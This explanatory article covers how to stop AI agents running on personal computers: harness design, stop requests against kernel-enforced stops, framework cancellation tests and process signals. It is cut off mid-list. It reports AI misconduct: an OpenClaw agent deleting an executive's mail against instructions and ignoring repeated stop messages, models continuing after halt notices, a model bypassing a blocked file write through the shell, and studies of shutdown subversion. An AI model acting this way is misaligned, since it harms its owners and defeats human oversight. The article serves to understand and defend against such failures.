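# Stopping AI agents that run on personal devices: what the operating system can and cannot guarantee

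## What an agent on a personal device consists of, and what stopping it means

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that carries out its requests on files, apps and services. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. Many agents now run on personal computers. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI read and write files and run commands on a developer's machine. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026, answers its owner over messaging apps and can browse the web, handle files and send messages on the owner's behalf.

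An AI agent on a personal device can keep working while nobody is watching, so its owner may need to stop it. Whether a method of stopping it works depends mostly on which part of the agent the method reaches. The most important part is the harness, an ordinary program that calls the model, runs the tools specified in the model's output and returns their results to the model.

### One request, from message to effect

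Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a mailbox by archiving last year's newsletters and declining any invitations that clash with a holiday. The harness combines this message with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation, and sends the text to the model. The model returns more text. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of how Codex works, this text is either a final reply to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to run a command and report its output.

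Here the first response would probably be a tool call that lists the newsletters. The harness may carry out the call in its own code, pass it to a separate tool program, or start a new process, which is the operating system's unit for a running program. Codex's shell tool starts new processes on the user's machine. To get into the mailbox, the tool presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets the agent act on an account. The harness then adds the tool's output to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a plain message instead of a tool call. Bolin mentions that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls, so one sentence from the user can start a long series of actions with no built-in pause.

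During the loop, one tool call moves 300 newsletters and another sends two refusals. Both calls have external effects, which are changes the agent makes outside its own processes, here on a mail provider's servers and in other people's inboxes.

A freeCodeCamp guide to OpenClaw describes a similar task. The owner asks over WhatsApp how much the phone bill is. The agent opens the carrier's website in a browser, logs in with stored credentials, reads the balance and due date, and replies over WhatsApp.

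### Where the parts run

The mailbox request can run in three arrangements.

| Part | Local harness, remote model | Local harness, local model | Cloud-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | User's device | User's device | Provider's machines |
| Model | Provider's servers | User's device | Provider's machines |
| Processes that tool calls start | Mostly the user's device | User's device | Provider's machines |
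| Mailbox | Mail provider's servers | Mail provider's servers | Mail provider's servers |

An agent in either of the first two columns is a local agent, because its harness runs on the user's device. Changing one setting can move an agent between these columns. According to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code* (2026), the Codex harness sends its requests to one of two OpenAI addresses or, with an option for open models, to an address on the user's machine. Some people use both remote and local models. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) describes running OpenClaw on a small computer in an office, mainly with Anthropic's remote Claude models, while trying to shift simple tasks to a local model to save money.

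Cutting the network connection stops a local harness from receiving new tool calls from a remote model, but an agent with a local model carries on with whatever it can do offline.

When an agent is hosted in the cloud, the device serves mainly as an interface to it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the loop and the tools are the same everywhere, but the code can execute in different places. According to Anthropic's glossary, a cloud session keeps running after the user closes the laptop. The same desktop app can start either a local or a cloud session, and a phone can steer a session running on a laptop at home, so the screen where someone types "stop" may not show where the harness is running. Perez (2026) argues more generally in *The Law of Stop* that control over an agent is divided among many actors, and that a stop at one place may leave activity running at another.

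### The operating-system terms

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and decides which programs get processor time, memory, files and network access. Everything else runs as a process, with its own identifying number and memory. When a process needs to open a file or contact a server, it sends the kernel a request called a system call. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the kernel as authorising requests from subjects (users and processes) to act on objects (such as files and network sockets).

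A running program, or process, can start other processes, which can start more, and together they make up a process tree. In the mailbox example, the harness might start a command shell, and the shell might start a mail script. Ending the harness does not by itself end the script.

Every process belongs to a user account, and the kernel decides what a process may do largely based on that account. A local agent normally runs under the account of the person who launched it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compares 116 standard operating-system mechanisms with their counterparts in agents and concludes that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of that user. The kernel does not distinguish between a script the user wrote and one the model wrote. In the paper's tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, one process could read another's environment variables,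 including secret keys, as long as both belonged to the same user. The shared account does help with stopping an agent, because the user can end any process that runs under it.

A permission gives a program a specific kind of access, such as reading a folder, using the microphone or controlling other apps. Withdrawing one is called permission revocation. A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced from outside a program, on the files, network and devices that program can reach. Bolin writes that Codex's own sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides but not to tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that connect an agent to services such as a calendar. A mail tool from an MCP server could therefore run outside the sandbox that confines the agent's shell commands.

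A background service is a program that runs without a window of its own. The operating system's service manager starts it and can restart it when it ends. OpenClaw runs as a background service. Its *Gateway architecture* describes one long-lived gateway process per machine, which holds all the messaging connections. On Linux the gateway runs under the service manager systemd, and on macOS it runs as a LaunchAgent. The configuration in the freeCodeCamp guide also wakes the agent every 30 minutes during the day to look for work, and a separate file holds scheduled tasks. Closing a chat window does not stop the gateway, the wake-ups or the scheduled tasks.

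### Why ordinary controls can stop an agent

Li and colleagues describe a language model on its own as a function from a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) to a probability distribution over the next token. Such a function has no side effects, so if the model outputs a request to delete 300 messages, none are deleted until the harness runs the matching tool. Stopping an agent therefore requires control over fairly conventional software. It doesn't require access to the neural network or depend on whether the model complies with a request to stop.

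*Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a system in which each agent is an ordinary Unix process that keeps the conversation, runs the commands and starts any helpers. The model is a remote service that holds no state between calls. Standard Unix tools can signal the local process, kill it or cap its resources. If the process dies while the model is generating an answer, the provider's server may well finish the answer, but the process will no longer be there to act on it.

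The argument has limits, because some tools run at the provider even when the harness is local. For example, Codex's tool list can include a web search that OpenAI's interface supplies. A more serious limit is that earlier tool calls may have started programs that no longer need the model. If an agent writes and launches a clean-up script, the script runs without any AI and will continue through its list even if the harness stops. Files also remain after the process that wrote them ends, including any that schedule future work.

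### The stop conditions

For these reasons, a quiet screen is poor evidence that an agent has stopped. Four separate tests, the stop conditions, have to hold:

1. No new action begins. The harness runs no further tool calls, and no further batch of newsletters moves.
2. Running work ends. The mail script that was halfway down its list has ended, along with anything it started.
3. Nothing restarts. No service manager, scheduled task or login item brings the agent back tonight or after a reboot.
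4. The agent's access has lapsed. Its permissions and credentials no longer work, so a leftover process, or a part running on someone else's server, cannot act on the mailbox.

A stop can easily meet some of these conditions and miss others. A stop button may prevent the next tool call while the current script keeps running. Killing the process tree satisfies the first two conditions at that moment, but a service manager may restart the agent within seconds. Cancelling the mail token protects the mailbox, but a harness that is still running can reach the user's files. How many conditions a stop needs to meet depends on the reason for stopping. Someone who has merely changed their mind about the newsletters can probably settle for the first two, while someone who suspects that the agent is following instructions planted in a malicious email needs all four.

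Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. A stop acts on processes and on access, but the archived newsletters and the two refusals are now data in other systems. NIST's notice makes a similar distinction. It defines external state as persistent changes outside the agent system, and its question about undoing and rolling back unwanted actions is separate from its questions about constraining an agent's access. Some effects are easy to reverse, such as the archiving of the newsletters, but the refusals have been sent, and the user can only follow them with an apology.

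Li and colleagues point out that agents also lack transactions, the database technique that makes several steps succeed or fail as a unit. They list rolling back effects that have already left the sandbox as an open problem. A fast stop can therefore leave a mailbox half sorted for its owner to repair.

### Stop requests, enforced stops and Anderson's criteria

A stop request is a message or button press that works only if the agent or its harness acts on it. If the user types "stop", the model has to stop issuing tool calls. If the user presses a button, the harness's code has to stop the agent, and that code can be wrong. Li and colleagues found one harness that reported a task as stopped while its process kept running. In an enforced stop, the operating system or another outside party ends the activity without the agent's cooperation.

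*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel was concerned about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run their own programs, which is close to the position of a misbehaving local agent. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program may do. The report's sample list includes STOP as a privilege, alongside READ, WRITE and DELETE.

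Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the mechanism can switch off its protection.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

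Li and colleagues applied these criteria to agents, under the names tamper-proof, non-bypassable and verifiable. Rules written into a model's instructions met none of them. The model might not follow the rules, other text in the same input can override them, and nobody can inspect a neural network well enough to show that it will follow them. By contrast, the freeCodeCamp guide includes a sample instruction file that forbids the agent to delete anything or to pay without confirmation, and calls these rules "hard boundaries the agent will not cross". The agent may follow them most of the time, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

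Code in the harness works better than a prompt, but it can still fail. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the working folder, but the check did not cover the shell tool. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell tool, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. All three agents could also write to their own settings files in the mode that skips approval prompts, though the experiment did not establish that the programs would adopt the changes. A stop button inside the harness could fail in similar ways, because it reaches only the processes the harness tracks and may depend on files the agent can edit.

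The kernel is in a stronger position because a process runs only when the kernel gives it processor time, and a program under an ordinary account cannot normally modify the kernel. Administrator rights considerably weaken the protection against modification.

Consumer operating systems do not meet the requirement of complete analysis. Anderson's report rejected a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions as too large to analyse and test completely, and the kernels in today's laptops and phones are far larger. Li and colleagues give sandboxes on the host machine full marks for verifiability, but their test is whether someone can check the policy in advance, which is easier to meet than Anderson's. An enforced stop through the kernel is much more dependable than a stop request, but no one has proved it correct from end to end.

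### Interruptibility as a question about learning

Research on AI safety often discusses stopping under the name interruptibility, which usually refers to a different problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It often rains, and on half of the robot's trips outside a human has to shut it down and carry it back in, so it earns nothing. This gives the robot more incentive to stay indoors, although its designers wanted the opposite. A learner in a similar position might learn to disable the "big red button" that humans use to stop it.

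Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions, in the long run it chooses actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some standard methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, whatever the learner actually does next. Sarsa uses the action the learner actually takes, even when that action is forced, so interruptions affect what it learns, but a small change to its update rule makes it safely interruptible.

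Their mathematics assumes that the button works: the designer sets the probability that a press takes effect and lets it rise towards one. On a laptop, that probability is in doubt. Killing a harness does not in itself retrain the model behind it, and even if the model does not resist interruption at all, a mail script it leaves running will continue until someone ends the script's process. The model's incentives matter mainly for stop requests, which need its cooperation.

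## Asking the agent to stop through its own interface

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to take no action until she said so. Yue was director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, according to PC Gamer. The agent, which was running on a Mac mini, began deleting mail without asking her, and Yue tried to stop it by texting it from her phone. Willison (2026), a programmer who reposted her account on his weblog, describes her screenshot of the conversation. She asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept posting the commands it was running, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini. The Daily Star's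 *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

Yue thinks her instruction to wait was lost during compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary to stay within the model's input limit. She said the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the screenshot shows the agent's commands and not the summary. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction and a model has no reliable record of what its input contained earlier.

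Compaction would explain why the deletions began, but not why three orders to stop had no effect, since Yue sent them while the deletions were under way.

### What happens to a typed "stop"

When a message arrives while the agent is working, the harness can either recognise it as a command and cancel the run, or treat it as ordinary conversation and pass it to the model.

OpenClaw recognises certain stop phrases, but only when they make up the whole message. Around the time of the incident, these were "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", according to OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. If Yue's version used that list, "stop" would have cancelled the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW" would not have. A test release that followed within days added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and began to accept trailing punctuation, according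 to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match her messages word for word. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything".

A second possible obstacle is that the model did not receive Yue's texts until after the deletions. *Streaming and queue mode*, an unofficial guide to configuring OpenClaw, describes a default setting that held every incoming message until the agent had finished its current turn. Yue's setting is unknown, so the model may instead have received her texts in time and carried on.

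According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness now tries by default to feed an ordinary message into the run in progress, but it does not interrupt a tool call already running. If the model has requested several calls in sequence, the harness lets the current one finish and skips the rest, while calls requested in parallel all go ahead. The harness then adds the user's message to the conversation and calls the model again, and the model's next output determines whether the work continues.

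Suppose the mailbox agent is archiving 300 newsletters with one script, and after 40 its owner types "leave the rest where they are". That is not one of the listed stop phrases, and the script is a single tool call, so the script will archive the other 260 before the model receives the message. OpenClaw warns users that a plain-language request to stop "does not confirm that the active turn stopped".

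Other products have similar delays. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, which covers a toolkit for building agents on GitHub Copilot, says that a message sent during a turn waits by default until the whole turn ends. Developers can choose a mode that tries to apply the message during the turn, but the document describes this as best-effort. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, the message takes effect after that call completes.

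### Whether the model complies

Once a request to stop reaches the model, whether the agent stops depends on the model. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured this by giving an agent a harmless job on a real server, which was to check disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes, then write a summary. After the agent's first or second command, the test software inserted a halt notice instructing any AI agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the runs, and in the other half as a message in the conversation, which is closer to a user typing "stop".

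The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in 0 of 40 runs, wherever the notice appeared. They ran about 2.5 further commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. When the notice was in the conversation, the models typically finished the job and then reported that someone had asked them to halt. All 20 of those final summaries mentioned the notice, compared with none of the 20 from runs where it was in command output. The scoring is strict, since an agent that runs two more read-only commands and then reports the halt counts the same as one that disregards it completely. But two more commands on Yue's inbox could have deleted a lot of mail.

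On the same server job, with the notice in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%), while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Twenty runs give a wide 95% confidence interval for Gemini, from 56% to 94%, but the gap between the two models is far too large to be chance.

How well an agent obeyed instructions before starting a job was a poor guide to how well it obeyed them midway. In a separate experiment, a login notice told AI agents to stay off the server. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs, although it had never obeyed an instruction to stop midway through a job. Gemini withdrew in only 11 of 20.

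Munirathinam then tried taking the decision away from the model. An interceptor, a piece of code in the harness, scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one, before the next call to the model. Six models did a simulated job with and without it:

| Method | Runs that stopped | Actions after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the model alone | 28 of 120 (23%) | 195 |
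| Interceptor in the harness | 120 of 120 | 0 |

Gemini accounts for 20 of the 28 stops on request, so the other five models together stopped in only 8 of 100 runs. The interceptor had a perfect score with six real models, and it never triggered by mistake in 60 runs without a halt notice. Its score is little evidence of how the models behave, because the code ends the loop whatever the model would have done next. The interceptor ends only the loop, so it would not stop a script that an earlier tool call had left running in the background.

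Most of these models are old (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025), so the results may not carry over to current models. But the newest model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, was among the five that stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs when asked, so the problem is not limited to the 2024 models.

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve agents, several built on models from 2026, in simulated tasks where another model pressured the agent to overstep its limits. A language model judged 47.1% of the episodes unsafe. This average covers sixteen kinds of failure, only some of which concern monitoring, interruption or correction, so it isn't the rate at which agents ignored stop requests. Explicit warnings about authority and safety reduced most kinds of failure.

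Models have also resisted shutdown in laboratory studies. According to Munirathinam, Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that several models subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their work, though in a contrived scenario where the model was warned that shutdown would come before it could finish. Yue's account doesn't require this kind of resistance, since a message waiting in a queue would have looked the same from her phone.

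### What a stop button reaches

A stop button avoids the problem of wording. In OpenClaw's own interface, the button calls a cancel function in the harness without going through the model. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that a stop for a whole conversation cancels waiting messages first and then the active run. If the run were cancelled first, the next waiting message could start a new one.

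The button still only sends a stop request, so nothing happens if the harness has frozen or the phone has lost its connection to the computer. If several people share an agent, one person's stop may leave another's queued request in place, since each request has its own rules about who may cancel it. A message that arrives just after the stop also stays in the queue and can start a new run once the old one has ended.

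Commands that the agent has put in the background can keep running after the harness reports a stop. To stop one from the chat, OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to kill the process by its session number. By contrast, Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, the manual for Hermes Agent, defines /stop as the command that kills all running background processes. Someone who switches between the two products could therefore stop different things with the same command. It helps to look up what /stop covers before needing it.

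### What a framework's cancel call guarantees

Many developers build their harnesses on a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop, the tool handling and the controls for pausing or cancelling a run. The stop button in such a product often calls the framework's cancel function, so anything that function fails to stop can keep running after the user presses the button.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. The study turned the ordinary meaning of "stop" into four guarantees:

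1. While a run is waiting for a person's approval, none of its actions that are subject to approval takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes after a pause, no action happens twice.
4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further action takes effect.

The frameworks don't formally guarantee all this. Khan argues that the names of the controls, and in some cases the documentation, lead people to expect it.

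The main tests used no AI model at all. Each was a tiny program with one control and one action, where the action wrote a line to a log at the moment it took effect. Khan fixed in advance what would count as a failure. The results were as follows:

| Failure | LangGraph (Python) | LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
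| Action completes during an approval pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has no approval step before actions |
| Action happens twice after resuming | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No result |
| Action takes effect after cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action takes effect after a reported timeout | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but the report comes only after the action |

The approval failure occurs when a model requests several actions at once. Suppose the mailbox agent asks to send a refusal, which needs approval, and to delete the invitation in the same turn. The framework pauses the refusal and prompts the owner, who reasonably assumes that everything is on hold, but the deletion goes ahead. Answering faster would not help, because in every failing test the other action finished before the framework returned control to a program that could pass on the owner's decision.

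Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to see when actions take effect during an approval pause. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval prompt took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval. The pause therefore works only from the next step onwards.

The cancellation failure has a different cause, which is that frameworks can't interrupt some tools. In Python, a framework can interrupt a tool written to pause and hand back control while it waits, and these tools stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. But many tools run in a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same process, which the framework has no safe way to interrupt. The program that requested cancellation receives confirmation, but the thread keeps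 running and still sends the email. In LangGraph.js, even tools that hand back control while they wait finished after the cancellation, because JavaScript offers no way to interrupt them from outside. A user can't tell from a button which kind of tool is running.

The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't let developers set its built-in timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, so they discover the problem while building the product. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect. These differences suggest that the failures are avoidable.

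To test whether real models trigger the approval failure, Khan ran four models through LangGraph, 300 times each. An action completed during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or about 18%. This happened in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. Whenever a model requested the risky combination of actions, the framework let the action through.

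The 18% comes from three tasks that Khan chose because they were likely to produce the combination, so it does not estimate how often this happens in everyday use. It also covers only approval pauses, not cancellations or timeouts. On another research group's customer-service tasks, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time, which avoids the problem. But GPT-4o requested two changes together in 9 of the 52 batches that included an action needing approval. On tasks that called for two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

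Khan also found thirteen user reports in the frameworks' public issue trackers that directly describe a failed pause, resume or cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it, as in Khan's own test. None of the thirteen describes an action completing while someone was deciding whether to approve it, though users might well not notice this failure.

### A gate outside the framework

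To fix this, Khan proposes a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it must send the gate a request, and the gate can release the action, hold it for approval or refuse it. After a cancellation, the gate refuses every request from that run, including any from a leftover thread that is still running, so an email the thread was about to send is not sent. In the same 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action completed during a pause.

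This guarantee holds only if every route by which the agent can affect the outside world passes through the gate, a condition Khan calls complete mediation. It is the same requirement as Anderson's rule that a reference monitor must always be invoked. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to the gate, that tool acts without approval and nobody gets a warning. The gate also cannot recall an action it has already released.

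The operating system can enforce part of the condition. Khan restricted the tools' processes so that they could reach only the gate's network address, and a tool the developer had forgotten to route through the gate then failed with a visible error. Network limits do not cover changes to local files or messages to other programs on the same machine, so Khan used further restrictions for those. These further restrictions matter a lot for a local agent, because much of its work is editing and deleting files. A developer has to build the gate in, so the owner of a finished product generally has to use the stop controls that came with it.

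### What a request does better than a kill

Despite these weaknesses, a request to stop can let the agent finish its current step, which killing the process cannot. If the mailbox agent archives each newsletter by copying it to a folder and then removing the original, killing the agent between the two operations leaves a duplicate. Killing a program while it is rewriting a file can leave the file truncated. An agent that honours a request can complete both operations and close its files before stopping.

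Under Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt notices, the agent should do only the minimum needed to reach a safe state, then report what it has done and why it stopped. The standard explicitly rules out an unfinished task as a reason to continue. Without that limit, an agent could treat dealing with the remaining 260 newsletters as part of stopping tidily.

The report is useful in itself, since the owner of a half-sorted mailbox needs to know which messages have been sorted. The harness can supply part of this information without relying on the model. When OpenClaw skips tool calls because of an incoming message, it records each one as skipped, which gives both the owner and the model a record of the actions that never ran. After a kill, the owner has to work out what was done from whatever logs and files remain.

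Whether to ask first therefore depends on what the agent might do in the meantime. If it is reorganising files and its owner has changed their mind, it makes sense to send the product's exact stop command, or press its stop button, and allow perhaps half a minute for the current step to finish. If the agent is deleting things, sending messages or possibly following instructions planted by someone else, waiting does more harm than stopping it mid-step. Yue sent four messages over three minutes, and the agent was running deletion commands throughout.

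## Ending the agent's processes on a desktop computer

Yue finally halted the deletions with an enforced stop, killing the processes on the Mac mini. But a kill ends only the processes it reaches, and an agent that has been working for an hour may have started many.

### How the kernel ends a process

On Linux and macOS, one process usually ends another by sending it a signal, a numbered notice that the kernel delivers. Pressing Ctrl-C in a terminal sends SIGINT, the kill command sends SIGTERM unless the user specifies another signal, and closing a terminal window normally sends SIGHUP. According to the Linux manual page *signal(7)*, all three end a process by default. But a program can ignore them or register a handler, which is code of its own that runs when the signal arrives.

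Suppose the script that archives newsletters is process 5210, and its owner sends it SIGTERM:

1. The kernel checks that the sender may signal process 5210.
2. It records the signal as pending.
3. When process 5210 is next about to run its own code, the kernel checks for pending signals. If the script has a handler for SIGTERM, the kernel saves the script's place and runs the handler. If the script ignores SIGTERM, nothing happens. Otherwise, the kernel ends the process.
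4. When a process ends, the kernel closes its files and network connections, frees its memory, gives any children it had to another process, and notifies its parent.

A good handler finishes the current newsletter, closes the files and exits. But a handler can also return without exiting, and the kernel then resumes the script where the signal interrupted it. A program can also block a signal, which leaves it pending until the program unblocks it. Pressing Ctrl-C again doesn't help then, because the kernel keeps only one pending copy. SIGINT and SIGTERM are therefore closer to requests than to enforced stops, since the program's own code can determine whether it stops.

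No program can catch, block or ignore the SIGKILL signal. When a process receives it, the kernel ends the process without running any more of the program's code. Programs can't catch, block or ignore SIGSTOP either, but it only pauses the process until another signal, SIGCONT, resumes it.

The Windows counterpart of SIGKILL is TerminateProcess. Microsoft's *TerminateProcess function (processthreadsapi.h)* states that the function stops every thread in the process and requests cancellation of any pending input or output, and that a process cannot prevent its own termination. The function returns before the process has ended, so a program that needs to be certain must then wait for the process to end. One gentler method is pressing Ctrl-C in a console. According to Microsoft's *Terminating a Process*, this makes a program exit through its default handler, but the program can install a different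 one.

Killing a process with SIGKILL or TerminateProcess does not take back data it has already passed to the kernel. According to the Linux man-pages' *_exit(3)*, whether pending output is cancelled when a process exits depends on the system. If the owner kills a mail tool while it is sending an email, the email may still go out.

### When a forced stop seems to fail

A process can stay in the process list after SIGKILL for several reasons, and the agent can still act in only some of those cases.

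**The process is waiting inside the kernel.** *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* (Down, 2024) describes a state that Linux process lists show as "D". A process commonly enters it while a storage device is copying data directly to or from the process's memory. The kernel must keep that memory in place until the device finishes, so it generally doesn't let even SIGKILL interrupt the wait. If the device never finishes, the process may stay in this state until someone reboots the machine.

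This is less common than it used to be. Linux 2.6.25 introduced a variant of this sleep that a fatal signal can end, and Down found 539 lines that refer to it in a recent version of the kernel's source code. Processes in the newer kind of sleep also appear as "D", so the letter alone doesn't mean that SIGKILL will fail. Windows has a similar delay, because a terminated process cannot exit until its pending input and output has finished or Windows has cancelled it.

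A process stuck like this is mostly a nuisance, because it cannot run any of its own code while it waits, and if SIGKILL is pending, the kernel ends it before it runs any more. However, the transfer it was waiting for may still complete, and a service manager may be unable to finish shutting the agent down. *Down* shows that systemd, the usual service manager on Linux, sends SIGTERM, waits, sends SIGKILL, and, if processes still remain, marks the service as failed and leaves the next step to the user.

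**The process belongs to another account.** On Linux, an ordinary user can generally signal only processes that run under the same account (Linux man-pages, *kill(2)*). If the owner once gave the agent administrator rights to install something, a process from that installation may be running under the administrator's account. In that case, the kernel will block the owner's signal, and the process can keep acting until someone with administrator rights ends it. Windows also requires a program to have a specific right before it can terminate another process.

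A process that has ended can still appear in the process list. Linux and macOS keep a small entry with its exit status until its parent process collects it, and until then the entry is called a zombie. A zombie runs no code, and sending it SIGKILL again changes nothing. A monitoring script can still count it as a running process, because the standard check for whether a process exists includes zombies. Process lists usually mark them "Z" or "defunct".

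### Why ending one process can leave others running

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a small web application. It opens a shell, which starts the application's server in the background and then runs tests against it. The server is detached, meaning it runs in its own session, separate from the terminal.

| Process | Number | Parent | Process group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 4100 | The user's terminal shell | 4100 |
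| Shell for the tool call | 4120 | 4100 | 4120 |
| Test run | 4121 | 4120 | 4120 |
| Detached server | 4122 | 4120 | 4122 |

The user now sends SIGKILL to 4100. The harness ends, so no further tool call can begin, but the other three processes keep running. The kernel gives the orphaned shell a new parent, normally process 1, the first process the system starts (usually systemd on Linux and launchd on macOS). When the tests finish, the shell exits and the server also becomes a child of process 1. The process list then shows no link between the server and the agent, so a search for descendants of 4100 will find nothing.

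On Linux, an orphan's new parent may have a process ID other than 1, because a process can register as a "subreaper" and adopt any orphans among its descendants. The Linux man-pages entry *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2026) mentions systemd as a user of this feature.

Some orphans end by accident, which can make killing the harness look more thorough than it is. If the test run sends its output to the harness through a pipe, a one-way channel between processes, its next line of output after the harness has gone triggers a signal called SIGPIPE, which ends a process by default. A server that writes to a log file never receives that signal. Closing the terminal may end some programs through another signal, SIGHUP, but not those that ignore it. A program also ignores SIGHUP if the process that launched it was ignoring it at the time. Killing the same agent twice can therefore give different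 results, depending on what it was running each time.

Windows doesn't end a process's children when the process ends. It also doesn't give them a new parent, so each child's record still contains the ID of a process that no longer exists. Task Manager's "End process tree" follows these parent links, so it can miss a process if an intermediate parent has already exited.

The order in which the user kills the processes also matters. Killing the harness first starts to remove the links between the processes. If the user kills the test run first, the harness reports a failed command to the model, which may well start the tests again. On Linux and macOS, the user can pause the harness with SIGSTOP, then list its descendants and pause them too, repeating the search until it finds no new ones. The user can then kill them all with SIGKILL, which works on paused processes. This still misses any process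 that had already lost its link to the harness.

The user should also list the processes again just before ending one, because the kernel eventually reuses process numbers and a number from an earlier list may now belong to another program. On Linux, software can avoid this problem by sending the signal through a process file descriptor, which keeps referring to the same process even if its number is reused.

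### Ending a group of processes together

A group kill avoids the need to track down each process, provided that the group contains everything the agent started.

**Process groups and sessions.** On Linux and macOS, every process belongs to a process group, which it inherits from its parent. Shells typically give each command line its own group so that Ctrl-C reaches every program in it. In the example, sending SIGKILL to group 4120 ends the shell and the test run but leaves the harness and the server running. According to the Linux man-pages, signalling a group succeeds if the signal is delivered to at least one member. If the group includes a process under the administrator's account, an ordinary user can therefore get a success report while that process keeps running.

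A session is a set of process groups, usually all those belonging to one terminal. Putting a server in a new session is a standard way to keep it running after the terminal closes, so a detached server is not necessarily suspicious. Linux has no call that signals a whole session, so a tool has to find the members and signal them itself. Linux does have a call that signals every process the user is allowed to signal, but using it to stop the agent would also close the user's desktop and lose any unsaved work.

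**Control groups.** Linux can also put processes into control groups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation of the feature, explains that each new process starts in the control group of the process that created it. It stays there unless something explicitly moves it, even if its parent exits or it starts a new session, which detaches it from its terminal.

If the user had launched the harness in its own control group, all four processes in the example would belong to that group, including the server. Writing "1" to the group's cgroup.kill file would send SIGKILL to every process in the group and in any groups nested inside it. The kernel would also kill any new process that one of them was starting at that moment, which a user working through a list by hand could miss.

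Another file, cgroup.freeze, pauses the whole group, so the owner of a mailbox can look at what the agent is doing before deciding whether to end it. Freezing can take a moment, and the kernel reports when it is complete. A frozen group can still be killed. A field called "populated" shows whether any live process, not counting zombies, remains in the group or its subgroups. After a kill, a value of 0 is good evidence that the group meets the second stop condition, that running work has ended.

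Control groups have several gaps:

- Someone has to put the harness in the group before it starts any other processes. Moving a running harness into a group leaves its existing children where they were.
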